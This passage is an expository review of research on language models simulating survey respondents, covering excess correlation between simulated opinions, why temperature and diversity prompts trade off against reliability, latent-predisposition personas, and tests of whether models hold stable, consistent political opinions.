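To test this, they estimated the average human answer for each profile. Gemini's answers correlated with that average at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the real participants' answers. The models' answers correlated less strongly with those of the actual person behind each profile, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

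A standard identity shows why this would tighten constraint. Let $c$ be a profile and $\mu_i$ the average answer to question $i$ among everyone who has it. Then

$$\operatorname{cov}(x_i,x_j)=\operatorname{cov}(\mu_i,\mu_j)+\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{cov}(x_i,x_j\mid c)\right]$$

The first term comes from differences between profiles. The second comes from people who share a profile but whose opinions still vary together, perhaps because of their upbringing or their friends. When a model answers each question in a separate call, nothing except the profile connects its answers, so the second term is zero. The correlation is then

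$$r_{ij}=\operatorname{corr}(\mu_i,\mu_j)\sqrt{R_i^2\,R_j^2}$$

where $R_i^2$ is the share of the variance in answers to question $i$ that the profile accounts for. In the European data this share averaged 0.19 for people, 0.70 for Gemini and 0.73 for GPT-5-mini. Suppose the profile averages for two questions correlate at 0.50. Differences between profiles would then contribute about 0.10 to the correlation among people, but 0.37 in GPT-5-mini's public. Among people the second term can add to this, though evidently not enough to close the gap.

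Barrie and Cerina's results fit this account. When they held the persona traits constant, constraint fell much further in the simulated publics than in the real one.

The account can also explain why some correlations come out too weak. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.28 between people's numerical skill and their choice in a gambling problem, but only about 0.11 for an OpenAI model working from demographic profiles. A demographic profile contains little information about numerical skill, so the model had little basis for connecting the two answers.

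Typical answers can't be the whole explanation, so the models must also exaggerate how much those answers differ between profiles. If a model gave exactly the human average for every profile, the profile would account for all the variation in its answers, but that variation would be only 0.19 of the human total. The variation due to the profile was actually 0.62 of the human total for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini, or 3.2 and 2.4 times the 0.19 found in people. On whether children should learn obedience, it was 1.22 for both models, so the profiles alone produced more variation than real people show from all causes combined.

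This can happen if a model picks the most common answer rather than the average one. Suppose 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are the same size. Party then accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in people's answers. If every persona gives its party's most common answer, all the Democrats support the policy, all the Republicans oppose it, and party accounts for 100 per cent of the variance. If two such policies are linked only by party, the correlation between answers on them is 0.01 among people and 1 in the simulated public.

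On some questions, the exaggeration is almost that large. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested two Claude and two Llama models on the General Social Survey and on the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Political views account for about 10 per cent of the variance in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variance in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5 per cent among people and up to 67 per cent in the models.

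These are extreme cases. When models gave single answers, the median excess across all questions and groupings was 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and survey. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. Group differences were also too large when the models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one, so picking the most common answer is not the only cause.

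A model's typical answer can also differ from the typical answer real people give. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that predicts each person's answer to be the most common one among people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the best models tied with the table. On the international questions, the table predicted 39 per cent of individual answers correctly, while models giving a single answer predicted 17 to 25 per cent.

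Suchecki and Florès found that the models often relied on the parts of the profile closest in meaning to the question. On a question about personal responsibility for climate change, how much the person cared about nature accounted for 62 per cent of what the profile could predict in GPT-5-mini's answers. In people's own answers it accounted for 25 per cent, less than their country did. When a model relies on the same few values for many questions, those values will pull its answers in the same direction.

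Removing the three most influential attributes for each question from 1,000 personas cut the variation due to the profile by almost half, so GPT-5-mini had been using those attributes. The remaining attributes gained influence but offset only a small part of the drop.

Noise in people's answers would make any profile look like a poor predictor of them. Suchecki and Florès calculated that for noise alone to explain the gap between people and GPT-5-mini, the typical question's reliability among people would have to be as low as about 0.22, far below the estimates that survey researchers usually debate.

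### A public of ideologues

Bang and colleagues write that a simulated public answers "like a population of ideologues". In Converse's 1958 data, the associations between domestic issues were about 2.3 times as strong among congressional candidates as among the public. Associations between opinions are stronger in simulated publics than in real ones by factors in the same range, although the questions and statistics differ.

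A simulated public made from ordinary persona prompts also lacks the divide Converse found between the few people who follow politics closely, whose opinions are more tightly linked, and everyone else. A persona labelled "Republican" gives roughly the standard Republican answers, even if the real person it is based on is one of the many Republicans who disagree with their party on abortion or health insurance.

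Simulated Europeans also report much more interest in politics than real ones. About 80 per cent of Gemini's personas and 89 per cent of GPT-5-mini's chose "quite interested", compared with 33 per cent of the people they were based on. More than half of the real participants were hardly or not at all interested, compared with 5 and 8 per cent of the simulated ones. Each question went to the model in a separate call, so the stated interest can't have caused the other answers to line up. But if the models portray a typical citizen as someone who follows politics, that could help explain both errors.

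The effect does not require party labels. The European personas had none, and their answers still fell into about half as many dimensions as the human answers. The values in each profile organised those answers, much as Converse thought a general attitude could hold many specific opinions together.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that evaluators should count it as a failure when simulated opinions have a cleaner structure than human ones. Such tidy data can look good because scales seem more reliable and factor analyses give clearer results.

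The reason models behave this way is less clear. Suchecki and Florès point to evidence that training on people's ratings makes a model's output less varied, but they do not claim that this caused their results. Neither of their models came with a base version for comparison.

### Why adding noise does not help

An obvious remedy is to raise the model's temperature setting so that it picks less likely tokens more often. If option $k$ has probability $p_k$, its probability at temperature $T$ becomes proportional to $p_k^{1/T}$. At a temperature of 2, an 80–20 split between two options becomes 67–33. Researchers have also told models that real people often hold mixed views, or added life stories to the personas.

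Random answers weaken correlations, but they also make each simulated person inconsistent. In the formula above, $R_i^2$ is the share of variance that comes from the profile. When each question is asked in a separate call, $R_i^2$ is also the test-retest reliability, because only the profile stays the same between calls. Any noise that weakens the correlations must therefore lower the reliability too.

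Among people, these are two separate quantities. The European profiles accounted for about a fifth of the variance in people's answers. Respondents to one of the American surveys Bang and colleagues used answered again after ten days, and the test-retest correlations were around 0.7. The surveys differ, but most of that gap must consist of stable opinions that a profile does not predict, and raising a model's temperature can't create such opinions.

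Bang and colleagues showed the trade-off by measuring both quantities. The table gives their results for Qwen on the ten-day survey, after they adjusted every method's answers to match the published percentages for each party. The correlation error is the distance between the simulated and human correlation matrices. The last two columns are ratios to the human value, so 1 is ideal.

| Method | Correlation error | Reliability | Correlation across subjects |
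|---|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Demographic persona | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Instruction to be diverse | 1.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| Added life story | 1.46 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| Demographic persona, made consistent | 2.54 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| Instruction to be diverse, made consistent | 2.24 | 0.93 | 1.59 |
| Stable individual deviations | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

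The life story method has the lowest correlation error, but its simulated people are less than half as reliable as real ones. Across all the remedies that Bang and colleagues tuned for this comparison, reliability ranged from 33 to 59 per cent of the human level. When simulated people answered the same question twice, they switched sides of the scale's midpoint 15 to 18 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for real respondents over ten days. A researcher who surveyed this simulated public twice would therefore find a lot of false opinion change.

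For the rows marked "made consistent", Bang and colleagues reduced the noise by lowering the temperature far below 1, so that each persona nearly always gave its most likely answer. Reliability rose almost to the human level, but the members of each party then converged on one pattern of answers, and the excess constraint returned.

Before any adjustment to published percentages, the instruction to be diverse reduced correlations across subjects by no more than about 15 per cent, and it made members of the same party even more alike. Every persona received the same instruction, and the model seems to have moved them all in similar ways.

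Adding noise is not a possible remedy for every model. Gemma puts nearly all its probability on one option, so raising the temperature barely changed its answers, and its correlations across subjects stayed at about 1.9 times the human level. GPT-6.1-Sol's answers were already at least as reliable as people's. Only some models and some remedies therefore produce unreliable answers, while all three models showed excess constraint.

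Running a model repeatedly doesn't restore the missing variation between individuals either. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini each question three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variation between runs was only 12 per cent of the variation among people that their profiles didn't explain.

### Giving simulated people opinions of their own

Bang and colleagues' solution is to give each simulated person stable departures from the party line, using what they call latent-predisposition personas. Besides the demographic profile, each persona gets a level of political engagement, priorities among six values, and a statement about each subject in the survey. One persona is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics. The prompt describes this person as somewhat more conservative on climate change than most people with similar politics, noticeably more liberal on regulating banks, and noticeably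 more conservative on taxes.

The researchers draw these traits at random and do not fit them to real individuals' answers. A quarter of the personas are highly engaged and have no stated departures from their side's usual views. Another 35 per cent have medium engagement and hold those views on about half of the subjects, while 40 per cent have low engagement and hold them on only about a fifth. Like Converse, the researchers link loosely bound opinions to a lack of interest, but they differ from him in making those opinions firm. They then lower the temperature so that each persona answers consistently, and match the overall results to published percentages.

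The last row of the table shows that with Qwen, the simulated people are nearly as consistent as real ones, and their opinions on different subjects correlate only slightly too strongly. Bang and colleagues then compared methods at the same reliability, 90 per cent of the human level, so that none could gain from random answers. Their method had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys, although in one the lead was small enough to be chance.

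Most of the improvement came from the subject-by-subject departures. Removing them raised the correlation across subjects from 1.10 to 1.44 times the human level on Qwen, and from 1.30 to 1.82 times on Gemma. Adding hobbies and daily routines instead gave much worse results, so the improvement did not come from longer prompts.

The link to political engagement mattered less. Dropping it slightly reduced the correlation error on the ten-day survey but also made the simulated people less reliable, so the experiment is weak evidence for Converse's idea that loose opinions are found mainly among disengaged people. In the human data from the same survey, independents gave more consistent answers than strong partisans, with test-retest correlations of 0.75 and 0.65. This fits better with Achen's view that most people have stable opinions than with the idea that less partisan people answer at random.

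Considerable errors remain. On Qwen, the correlation error was 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people. The improvement is also limited to the subjects the prompt names. When Bang and colleagues stated departures on three subjects in the prompt but left out veterans' care and taxes, opinions on those two were about as over-correlated with everything else as they had been with ordinary personas.

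With GPT-6.1-Sol, the new personas had the lower correlation error when the researchers adjusted only for overall percentages (2.47 against 3.91), but the higher error when they also adjusted for percentages within each party (2.22 against 1.91). The model applied each departure to every question on the subject, so a persona who was conservative on taxes was conservative on all the tax questions. Correlations within a subject were about twice as strong as among people, so the excess correlation had partly moved from the questionnaire as a whole to its individual sections.

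Simulated people also remained easier to influence than real people. In an experiment with real Americans, reading a news-style message about a policy area shifted opinions on it by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The shift was 0.64 for Qwen's ordinary personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for the new ones.

The looseness in these publics comes from the researchers' random draws, so the method's success does not show that a model has learned how loosely people's opinions fit together. The model still contributes something, because when Bang and colleagues applied the same departures directly to the answer probabilities instead of putting them in the prompt, the method barely helped on Gemma, though it worked almost as well on Qwen.

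Another way to supply the missing individuality is to add real people's answers from earlier surveys. *Matching-LLM* (2024) did this, which brought the correlations closer to the human ones. But the earlier answers alone did just as well without the model. In the American data, the model on its own gave a usable correlation for only 19 of the 30 pairs of questions, presumably because every simulated person gave the same answer to some questions.

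### Narrow publics and reversible politics

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) also found far too little variation among simulated people. They took choices that 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults had made between pairs of policy proposals, and had open models from three families simulate those people choosing between the same pairs. They then placed the real and simulated people on a two-dimensional map according to their choices. In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was 0.4 to 10.5 per cent of the variance of the real people's.

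This is compatible with the finding that simulated publics are too polarised, because correlations do not depend on how far apart people are. If half of a public answers 3.9 on every issue and the other half answers 4.1, its opinions correlate perfectly, although everyone nearly agrees. GPT-5-mini's European public showed a milder combination of small differences and strong correlations. Its answers varied only 62 per cent as much as people's and had about half as many effective dimensions.

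The percentages from the maps may overstate how little the simulated people differ. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia rotated and rescaled each model's map until its policy proposals lined up as closely as possible with those on the human map. The match was still poor. In Chile, the distances between proposals on the two maps correlated at 0.14 at most. If the researchers used the usual least-squares fit, a poor match would shrink the model's whole map, including the people on it. Some of the missing variance could then come from the mismatch in how the policies relate to one another, rather than from a lack of differences between the simulated people.

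The political divisions in these publics depended heavily on one line of the prompt. Each persona included the person's position on a left–right scale, given as a bare number. For one model, Qwen3-32B, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia added labels marking the ends of the scale as "extreme left" and "extreme right". They then compared the proposals that divided left from right among the simulated people with those that did so among the real people.

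In Chile, the labels changed the correlation between the simulated and human left-right divisions from −0.44 to 0.41. Before the change, the simulated left had tended to favour proposals that the real right preferred. In France and Brazil, the correlation was already positive, and the labels raised it from 0.49 to 0.83 in France and from 0.41 to 0.77 in Brazil. These figures are for the original order of the proposals, but the correlation also rose in all three countries when the order was reversed.

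Matching the political divisions better did little to improve the rest of the simulation. The labels changed 21 to 28 per cent of all choices, but agreement with the real individuals rose by only 3 to 4 percentage points. In Chile, the simulated people became even more alike.

Both the narrowness and the reversal make sense if answers come almost entirely from the profile. Little else distinguishes one simulated person from another, so a model that misreads the left–right number can reverse a whole set of opinions at once. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia removed the number in Chile, the model's choices no longer usefully indicated whether the real person was on the left or the right. Bang and colleagues' personas stated party and ideology in words, which makes that mistake less likely, and their simulated parties differed in the correct direction but by too much.

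## Knowing which opinions go together

Knowing which opinions people tend to combine is different from holding that combination. A political scientist can predict what a socialist thinks about free trade without being a socialist. The two are related among citizens, since Freeder and colleagues found that people with stable views mostly know which positions go together and agree with their party. They could be completely unrelated in a language model, because the training text contains every party's bundle of views and the model can learn them all without adopting any.

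Here, a model "knows" that two opinions go together if learning one of a person's opinions helps it predict the other. Researchers test this by asking the model either to answer as the person or to predict the person's answers. Neither method shows how the model would answer by default.

### Agents given one opinion

Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Beyond Demographics*, using a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements from "certainly false" to "certainly true". The statements concerned facts rather than policies, such as whether states with stricter gun laws have fewer gun deaths, or whether anyone can talk to the dead. A factor analysis sorted the statements into nine clusters, chosen so that opinions correlated within a cluster but not between clusters. One cluster had twelve statements about the supernatural, and another had six on partisan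 subjects such as guns, unions and global warming.

The researchers had four models role-play each respondent from a demographic description that included political leaning. They then added the respondent's real opinion on one statement and asked each model about others. The table shows the average distance between the model's answers and the respondent's, so lower is better.

| Model | Demographics only | Plus an opinion from the same cluster | Plus an opinion from another cluster |
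|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 1.60 | 2.16 |

A related opinion helped every model, while an unrelated one did little or made things worse. The models were not just repeating the answer in the prompt. When Chuang and colleagues stated each opinion in two opposite forms, one "certainly true" and the other "certainly false", ChatGPT's error rose only from 1.34 to 1.41.

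But most of ChatGPT's improvement came from a few clusters. The extra opinion cut its error from 2.58 to 1.26 on the supernatural statements, but only from 1.41 to 1.34 on the partisan ones. The description, which included political leaning, had also made little difference on the partisan statements, where ChatGPT's error was 1.43 without it. Someone who believes in talking to the dead will probably believe in ghosts too, and a model could predict that from the meaning of the words. Connecting opinions about gun deaths with opinions about unions, as the partisan statements require, takes some knowledge of American politics.

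### Opinions with nothing obvious in common

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, a 2025 paper for the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, Ma and Powell tested this harder kind of connection. They asked 376 American adults how much they agreed with 64 statements on many subjects. Agreement that the government should prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society, although the statements are about different subjects.

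For each pair of statements, the researchers gave GPT-4o one of the five possible answers to the first and asked it to predict the same person's answer to the second. They then calculated the correlation between the supplied and predicted answers. Across all 2,016 pairs, these correlations had a 0.80 correlation with those found in human answers. Similar wording skewed the model's predictions somewhat, but the figure was still 0.77 for pairs with dissimilar wording.

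This design separates knowing which opinions go together from holding them. GPT-4o had to fill in the opinions of someone who strongly agrees about climate change and of someone who strongly disagrees. It can't hold both sets, so its success doesn't show which, if either, it would express by default.

The 0.80 is less impressive than it looks. The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76 and roughly followed a bell curve, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. If the bell curve is centred on zero, a model that always answered −1 or 1 and got every sign right would also score $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. GPT-4o presumably got some signs wrong, so its answers probably reflected the strength of the correlations as well. Robinson's simulated publics also suggest this, because the order of question pairs from weakest to strongest correlation was much the same as among real people.

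Ma and Powell also had GPT-4o predict individuals' exact answers from eight of their other answers. When those answers were to the statements closest in wording to the target, GPT-4o was right 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 49.6 per cent for a statistical model trained on other participants and 29.4 per cent for chance. With eight dissimilar statements, GPT-4o was right 41.9 per cent of the time and the trained model 45.5 per cent. In both cases, GPT-4o achieved more than three quarters of the trained model's improvement over chance without being trained on the survey. The researchers made the task somewhat easier by picking the dissimilar statements that correlated most strongly with the target.

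### Demographics or earlier opinions

People's earlier opinions are not always so well chosen. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) used about 119,000 statements that 5,775 people had agreed or disagreed with on the website Debate.org between 2007 and 2018. The subjects ranged from God to chess. Nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters predicted the most recent 20 per cent of each user's stances. They saw the user's demographic profile, earlier stances, both or neither. The researchers removed earlier statements that nearly duplicated the ones to be predicted.

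The score is macro F1, the average of a model's F1 scores for "agree" and "disagree". The F1 score for each answer is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's predictions of that answer that were right and the share of real cases of that answer that it found. Both answers count equally, so a model can't do well by always choosing the more common one. Random guessing scores about 50.

| | Neither | Demographics | Earlier opinions | Both |
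|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| All subjects, best model (Phi-4) | 52.5 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 |

Malone and colleagues conclude that demographics matter more for subjects tied to identity, such as politics and religion, and that earlier opinions matter more for questions of taste. But their demographic profiles include political and religious ideology. One sample profile describes a libertarian agnostic, and the model has to predict that person's view on whether the universe needs a God to explain it. This is closer to predicting one opinion from another than to predicting an opinion from age or income. So the near tie on politics and religion doesn't show that social background predicts opinions as well as a person's other views do.

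It is hard to tell whether the low scores are due to the models or the task, because Malone and colleagues had no human forecasters or trained statistical model for comparison, and many of the earlier stances were irrelevant to the question. Providing more stances did not consistently help, and most models did worse with more than 50.

Much longer records can also fail to help. Suchecki and Florès describe an analysis of "digital twins" (simulations of particular people) in which a model's accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's survey answers. They also note that agents built from two-hour interviews predicted survey answers better than agents given only demographics, so the form of the information may matter as well as the amount.

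### Why good guesses exaggerate

If models capture a fair amount about which opinions go together, it is puzzling that they simulate publics whose opinions are so much more tightly linked than those of real people. One possible explanation is that models give a best guess of each person's opinions, and these guesses vary less than people's actual opinions do.

In a hypothetical survey, twenty people answer two yes-or-no questions. Ten say yes to the first, and seven of them also say yes to the second. The other ten say no to the first, and three of them say yes to the second. The two answers correlate at 0.40. A forecaster who knows these figures but sees only each person's first answer could predict the second in several ways.

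| Second answer | Variance relative to people | Gap between the two groups | Correlation with first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's real answers | 100% | 40 points | 0.40 |
| The chance of a yes (70% or 30%) | 16% | 40 points | 1.00 |
| The likelier answer | 100% | 100 points | 1.00 |
| A random draw using those chances | 100% | 40 points | 0.40 |

The stated chances are exactly right, but they vary far less than people's answers and follow completely from the first answer. Picking the likelier answer restores the variance and is right for 14 of the 20 people, which is the best anyone can do with this information. But it simulates the population badly because it removes the six people who don't fit the pattern. The random draw reproduces the correlation on average, but it is right only 58 per cent of the time. Two draws for the same person would also match only 58 per cent of the time,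 which is the instability Bang and colleagues found when they added noise to simulated people.

This could account for much of the exaggeration in Ma and Powell's results, even if GPT-4o's estimate of every association were accurate. They asked for one prediction and correlated it with the only opinion the model had been given. Suppose two questions on a five-point scale both average 3, have the same spread and correlate at 0.40. For people who answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the first question, the best guesses for the second, rounded to whole numbers, are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Those guesses correlate with the first answers at 0.89.

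The same arithmetic may explain a result in *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), in which models estimated people's scores on various psychological scales from five personality traits. The correlations between the estimated scores had the right signs but were too strong, which the paper calls "structural amplification". A forecaster with perfect knowledge would tend to produce the same pattern, because every estimate comes from the same five numbers.

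If the explanation is right and the models leave out only individual variation, they should still get the gap between groups right. Suchecki and Florès measured how far the models' answers moved when the average human answer for a profile moved by one point. Gemini's moved by 1.15 points on average and GPT-5-mini's by 0.91, both close to the one point that the explanation predicts.

These averages hide large errors on particular questions. For each one-point change in the human average, Gemini's answers moved by 2.0 points on whether most people can be trusted, but by only 0.28 on interest in politics. The models also give too much weight to the values closest in meaning to the question, as they did with caring for nature and climate change. Their answers behave like guesses about a typical person, but an ordinary regression fitted to other people's answers guessed much better from the same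 profiles. Its predictions correlated with the real individuals' answers at 0.44, while neither model reached 0.30.

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) found a similar imbalance when models simulated how people respond to misinformation. The models overstated the influence of people's attitudes and habits and tended to understate the influence of their social networks. Some of this might happen because the models pick the likelier answer for each person, which erases small gaps between groups as well as enlarging others. If 60 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another would say yes, the model answers yes for everyone in both groups. But the paper also found that the models' explanations focused on the individual traits that misinformation research emphasises, so the models may have learned a lopsided account of what drives people.

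*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models often do better when asked to describe a whole population at once, which suggests that playing individuals is part of the problem. Some models could state how a group's answers were distributed but did worse when they had to generate a series of answers with that distribution. The paper recommends asking the model for the distribution and using another program to make the random draws.

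Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports a larger gap. Simulating 996 people from demographic personas roughly tripled the error compared with asking the model once for the overall distribution. Prolific recruits human research participants, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but the comparison is between two uses of a model rather than between models and people.

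Getting the percentages right on each question is easier than getting the links between questions right, and the evidence on those links is less encouraging. Ma and Powell found that neither repeated sampling nor asking for probabilities improved GPT-4o's estimates much. When Bang and colleagues drew answers at random from the probabilities that Qwen and Gemma assigned to the options, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was still 1.4 to 1.8 times the human one. Draws from correct probabilities would have reproduced the human gap, so some of the exaggeration seems to come from what the models have learned about people, and not only from how researchers elicit the answers.

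The training that turns a base model into an assistant may add to the problem. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, in which base models matched the distribution of Americans' answers more closely than the further-trained versions and better preserved differences between demographic groups. They also cite Jang and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models kept giving the same answer for the same persona on more than half of the questions in a public-opinion benchmark.

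## Whether a model's answers are stable enough to count as opinions

A model that can predict what other people think may have no stable answers of its own. Researchers need to check whether its answers are stable before asking whether they form a bundle, because answers made up on the spot look just like issue-by-issue opinions.

When the same Americans answered the same questions in several interviews, many of the changes in their answers looked random. Converse proposed that some people had a real opinion and kept it, while the rest had none and picked an answer at random. He called these random answers non-attitudes. In the extreme case, the second group made up as much as 80 per cent of the public. Pollsters have also collected opinions on policies that do not exist.

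Random answers to two questions do not correlate, and neither do firm but unrelated opinions, so a reader can't tell them apart from a table of correlations. Random answers also distort averages. If 5 per cent of people support a policy and a fifth of respondents choose yes or no at random, a survey will report about 14 per cent support. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?* argues more generally that random error in multiple-choice answers biases substantive conclusions.

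### Asking the same question differently

Repeating a question can be a weak test of whether a language model's answers are stable. At a temperature of zero, a model that assigns "yes" a probability of 51 per cent will output "yes" every time, but a trivial change of wording may switch every answer to "no".

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, separate these two kinds of variation with a standard identity:

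$$\operatorname{Var}(C)=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\operatorname{Var}(C\mid s)\right]+\operatorname{Var}_s\left(\mathbb{E}[C\mid s]\right)$$

A model's score on a political questionnaire can vary between repeated answers to the same prompt and between different versions of the prompt. In the larger models tested, lowering the temperature reduced the first kind of variation and increased the second, while the total stayed roughly the same. A model can therefore look stable when given one prompt repeatedly at a low temperature, even though its score still changes with the version of the prompt.

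Better tests change the prompt but leave the issue alone:

| Test | What changes |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording of the question |
| Option order | The order of the answers, or the letters and numbers that label them |
| Answer format | Whether the model picks an option or writes freely |
| Translation | The language |
| Reversed question | Which side a "yes" supports |
| Opposed prompts | Which position the prompt presumes or asks the model to defend |
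| Counterargument | Whether the prompt includes a case against the model's answer |

A respondent with a real opinion should pass most of these tests, although a counterargument can reasonably change a real opinion too.

### Random answers that look centrist

Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass to eight open models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, option order and other prompt features. The Political Compass is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It scores respondents from −10 to 10 on two axes, economic (left–right) and social (libertarian–authoritarian).

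Option order alone can make a model appear to have an ideology. If "strongly disagree" always comes first, a model that always picks the first option will score 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 on the social one. Those scores look clearly authoritarian, although the model has ignored every statement. Averaging over different orders and labels brings both scores to zero, which makes the same model look like a centrist.

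The smallest model they tested, a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, did land near the centre. It chose one of the two strongest options almost 80 per cent of the time, but only half of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, as they would by chance. Someone with strong views of both kinds could produce the same figures, but the model was probably not responding to the statements at all. When the researchers told it to answer as a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian, still only half of its answers pointed in the assigned direction.

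The 27-billion-parameter version clearly responded to the personas. By default, about 70 per cent of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction. When answering as a left-wing libertarian, it gave answers in that direction to 94 per cent of the social statements.

### Early evidence of fair consistency

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that large models were more stable than earlier work had suggested. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, with paraphrases and translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese. For each set of related questions, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the options:

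$$\text{inconsistency} \propto \sum_i D_{\text{JS}}(C^*\,\|\,P_i)$$

$P_i$ is the set of probabilities for version $i$ of the question, and $C^*$ is the set closest on average to all the $P_i$. $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The result is 0 if the probabilities never change. With two options, it is about 0.46 if the model switches completely from one to the other.

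Models with at least 34 billion parameters answered fairly consistently across paraphrases, languages and related questions on one topic. They were generally a little less consistent when writing freely than when choosing an option. On related questions about American topics, the average inconsistency was 0.19 for the Llama 3 assistant and 0.29 for 84 human participants.

This comparison favours the models. A person's choice counted as a probability of 100 per cent, so any change of side scored the maximum inconsistency. A model that moved from 60–40 to 40–60 would also have changed sides, but would score less than a fifth of the maximum. A model split 50–50 on every question would appear perfectly consistent.

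Flat probabilities may help explain why base models seemed more consistent than assistants, because they would produce small changes on every topic whether or not the model had an opinion. The Llama 3 base model averaged 0.12 and stayed between 0.07 and 0.20 on every topic, while the assistant ranged from 0 to 0.45.

Inconsistent answers on a topic can still reflect stable opinions. For example, a person can think euthanasia is morally wrong and still want it to be legal. The paraphrase test avoids this problem, and on that test, too, the large models did about as well as people or better.

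### Prompts that presume opposite opinions

A model can answer consistently when a question is reworded and still change its answer when the prompt presumes a different opinion. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests this with 114,745 pairs of prompts based on Wikipedia's accounts of controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development.

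Another language model rated how far the two responses agreed, from −2 to 2, and the researchers converted the average to a scale from 0 to 100. A pair with one refusal scored 50 and a pair with two scored 100. Scores ranged from 7.4 to 68.8. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, excludes all pairs that contain a refusal.

| Model | Score | One refusal | Two refusals | Score without refusals |
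|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.9 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.5 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 19.5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 19.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (base model) | 7.4 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 7.3 |

The Claude models score just as high without refusals (last column), which does not support Gupta and colleagues' view that refusals explain much of the variation between models. In 15 per cent of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 also answered both prompts by saying it lacked information. Even if all those pairs received full marks, its remaining answers would average at least 63.

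The top scores are also too low, because the rating model was too strict. It gave an average of 82 to pairs of responses that the researchers had written to agree with each other, while human raters gave a sample of those pairs 99.

GPT-4o was among the models that Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent, yet it scored only 25 here. The tests measure different things, because a neutral question elicits a model's usual answer, whereas "explain why you believe" specifies which answer to defend. A model that defends both sides may just be following instructions, as a debater does. But if its responses present both positions as its own beliefs, neither response is good evidence of its opinion.

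Reasoning before answering improved Qwen3-235B's score from 43 to 57 but left Claude Sonnet 4's unchanged. *VALCON* (2026) extends this kind of test by checking whether a model applies the same value principle in two roles.

### Nine models on 24 disputes

Most tests of political opinion use American issues. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 subjects, most of them international. They used five techniques: asking directly, adding an argument against the model's first answer, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and translating it into the languages of the countries involved. They worded each technique three ways and counted the majority answer as the model's stance.

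The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 model-issue combinations (55 per cent). If the models had chosen between two sides at random, the stance would have stayed the same in at most one case in eight, so these answers can't all be non-attitudes.

The models differed greatly, however. Grok-3-mini kept its stance on 19 of the 24 issues, while Mistral-7B did so on only five. Answering by coin flip would have kept the same stance on about three.

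Three answers are too few to measure a stance precisely. Even if the techniques had no effect, a model that chose one side 70 per cent of the time would have the same majority under all five techniques only about 30 per cent of the time. Some of the changes may therefore be due to chance.

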